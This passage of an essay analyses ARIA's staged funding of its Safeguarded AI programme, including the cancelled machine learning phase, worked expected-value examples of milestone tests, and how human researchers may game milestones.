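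ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams, at roughly £2.5–3.5 million each, to build verified software for security-critical uses. The teams will work in eight-week sprints. An independent red team will test the results in every cycle by attacking the software, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. ARIA reviews applications in quarterly batches and, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, may make no awards in some of them.

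### A useful option and a different claim

Funding in stages helped ARIA because it had committed at most £1 million to the first phase of the machine learning area and could still move the other £18 million. The first phase paid for proposals, but ARIA stopped before choosing among them because of progress at AI companies. It could have learned about that progress by waiting, without funding the first phase.

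ARIA also nearly missed the chance to stop. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so late, even though it had reserved the right in the April call to fund nobody. A senior colleague who was not running the programme suggested it. A funder is more likely to use its right to stop if someone outside the project has to ask, on a fixed date, whether it should.

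Dalrymple predicted that ordinary AI would soon acquire the missing capabilities, so outsiders can partly check whether stopping was correct. He already looks right about finding proofs, given AI's results in mathematics in 2026. Those results are weaker evidence that off-the-shelf models can build a trustworthy model of a power grid, or train a controller that has proven safety bounds and beats uncertified ones. If they still can't do these things when the programme ends in late 2027, ARIA probably stopped too early.

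The programme's central claim changed as well. In 2024 ARIA hoped to show rivals that they could keep superhuman AI inside systems with guarantees without giving up too much. By 2026 it hoped to protect society from attacks and faulty software. A verified firewall may reduce some of the risk from AI, but its success would not show that the original plan could work. ARIA published its reasons for the change and kept the old thesis online. Its statement in November 2025 that its conviction in the vision was "unchanged" is harder to accept now that it has largely given up on the agreement between rivals.

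The economic claim has changed less than it seems. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted an application worth billions of pounds in total, and Ammann now wants applications worth hundreds of millions a year. At Dalrymple's discount rate, £200 million a year indefinitely has a present value of about £3.8 billion. The safety claim needs a new estimate, because the new programme may not reduce existential risk by the same amount as the original, which matters to a funder who supported the original for that reason.

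Cancelling one area also disrupted the others. The machine learning organisation was supposed to approve the software teams' requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of their code in 2027. ARIA has to find someone else to do both, and Ammann lists long-term maintenance among the programme's open questions.

### What a test is worth

ARIA benefited from being able to stop when circumstances changed. A funder can gain more by planning a test of the project itself.

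Suppose a project costs £10 million and has a 5% chance of producing a benefit worth £300 million. The expected benefit is £15 million, so funding it all at once has a net expected value of £5 million. Now suppose the first £1 million of the budget pays for a test that 90% of eventual successes and 20% of eventual failures would pass, and the funder stops if the project doesn't pass.

The chance of a pass is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23.5%. The funder always spends £1 million but spends the other £9 million only after a pass, so the average cost is £3.1 million. The project has a 4.5% chance of passing and succeeding, which is worth £13.5 million. The net expected value is therefore about £10.4 million. A pass raises the chance of success from 5% to 19% (4.5 ÷ 23.5).

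The gain comes from stopping failures early, minus the cost of stopping some successes by mistake:

gain = 0.95 × 0.8 × £9m − 0.05 × 0.1 × £291m = £5.4m

The £291 million is the benefit of a success minus the £9 million still needed to achieve it. The table shows what happens as more failures pass the test.

| Failures that pass | Chance of success after a pass | Net expected value | Gain from staging |
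|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | £10.4 million | £5.4 million |
| 50% | 9% | £7.8 million | £2.8 million |
| 80% | 6% | £5.3 million | £0.3 million |
| 90% | 5% | £4.4 million | −£0.6 million |

In the last row, projects that would succeed and projects that would fail are equally likely to pass the test, so it is uninformative and the funder abandons one project in ten at random. The funder would do better to ignore the result, because a project that fails the test still has a 5% chance of success and needs only 3% to justify the remaining £9 million.

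If success were worth £30 billion, however, stopping good projects by mistake would cost about £150 million on average, far more than the £6.8 million saved by stopping bad ones. A funder who believed a claim that large, and had nothing else to fund, would continue even after a failed test.

If a funder has other projects to fund, staging is worthwhile however large the benefit is. With £100 million, it could fund ten of these projects in full and expect 0.5 successes. If it used the test that 20% of failing projects pass, it could start about 32 projects with the same money and expect 1.4 successes. There may not be 32 comparable projects in theoretical safety research, though.

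The gain from funding in stages also depends on when the test happens. The checkpoint for ARIA's software teams comes after at least 40% of their contract. In the £10 million example, testing after spending £4 million instead of £1 million reduces the gain from £5.4 million to £3.1 million. A pause between stages can reduce the gain even more. If there is a one in three chance each year that superintelligence arrives and makes the work useless, a one-year pause would cut the expected benefit by a third and reduce the gain to £0.9 million.

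### Choosing a milestone

Like ARC's 6–12 month test, any milestone needs a date and a definition of failure before the work starts. The funder should also say in advance what it will do with each result. Some conditions can depend on events outside the project. In 2024, for example, ARIA could have announced that it would cancel the machine learning award if ordinary models reached a certain score before anyone signed the contract.

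A milestone should also be much more likely to be met if the approach works than if it doesn't. ARIA expected its theorists to deliver a full specification of their mathematical language in September 2026. Anyone can check whether they did, but a team could fully specify a language that engineers find useless. If 95% of sound approaches and 80% of unsound ones would meet the milestone, meeting it raises an approach's chance of success from 5% to only 5.9%.

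Dalrymple's criteria for choosing applications provide a basis for a better test. He wanted problems that come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial, through routine for existing methods, to far beyond what is practical today. Solving the small ones shows little. Suppose half of sound approaches, but only 2% of unsound ones, could solve a problem just beyond existing methods. Solving it would raise the probability that an approach is sound from 5% to 57%. But half of sound approaches would fail, so a funder should treat solving it as a reason to expand a project and set an easier condition for continuing one.

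Finally, the first test should address the step most in doubt, if that test is affordable. Suppose a theory needs both a proof and assumptions that fit real AI. The proof costs £6 million to attempt and has a 60% chance of success. The assumptions cost £1 million to check and have a 25% chance of being right. The chance that both work is 15% in either order, but if the funder stops after a failure, checking the assumptions first reduces average spending from £6.6 million to £2.5 million.

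Researchers can sometimes check a theorem's assumptions before proving it, by supposing it is true and asking whether a real system could meet them. For the off-switch theorem, they would have asked whether anyone could build a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility. Dalrymple's decision to bring the applications work forward follows the same logic. Because AI can now prove many precisely stated conjectures cheaply, a proof is less often the most informative milestone for a funder.

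### Where staging goes wrong

Researchers who need the next payment have a reason to choose easy milestones and to aim their work at passing them. ARIA asked applicants for the £18 million award to propose their own milestones, though it planned to revise them with the winner. If gaming raised the share of failing projects that pass the test from 20% to 80%, nearly all the gain in the £10 million example would disappear.

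Outside judges make gaming harder. Dalrymple wanted the applications teams to evaluate the machine learning work, and the new cybersecurity teams will face independent attackers. Proof checkers also help, because a proof has to cover every case, not only the tested ones. But a checker can't detect when a team has specified the wrong property, so Ammann expects human reviewers to concentrate on specifications and assumptions.

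Even honest researchers may drift towards work they can measure. Dalrymple favoured information technology partly because its feedback is faster, and Ammann describes verified systems as the most measurable of the programme's expected impacts. Choosing measurable work may be sensible when time is short, but it has taken the programme further from guarantees about superhuman AI. A funder can protect less measurable work by giving it a separate budget and a looser standard. For theory, ARIA planned to judge success largely by how much the teams built on one another's results. This standard rewards collaboration, but a small group of theorists could score well on it with mathematics that nobody else uses.

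Some theory is useful only when it is complete. Staging can still work for it, because the early work can show whether the rest is worth funding. But staging can also stop a good project before its value becomes visible. MIRI's paper on delayed feedback later helped lead to logical induction, but external reviewers disliked it, and a milestone that required their approval might have ended the work. In the £10 million example, staging loses money if the test stops more than about 47% of eventual successes, even if it also stops 80% of failures. If no early result can do better than that, the funder should either pay for the whole project or not fund it.

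Short grants are also hard on staff. Few people can leave a job or move to Britain for three and a half months of funding, and the teams preparing for ARIA's large award learned that it was no longer available. Strong researchers may avoid a funder with that reputation. A funder could afford to promise £1 million in wind-down pay if the £10 million project stops, since this would cost £0.8 million on average and still leave a gain of £4.6 million.

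ARIA did honour its existing contracts. The first-phase application projects continued to their planned end dates, and the tooling teams kept their funding and objectives. ARIA also planned to let theorists change problems every few months, so that they could abandon a failed idea without losing their grant. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven theory projects as closed, including one on learning-theoretic AI safety, and at least eleven as active. A closed project may have finished on schedule or ended early. Other funders could learn more from the list if ARIA added each project's milestones, whether the team met them, and what ARIA decided as a result.
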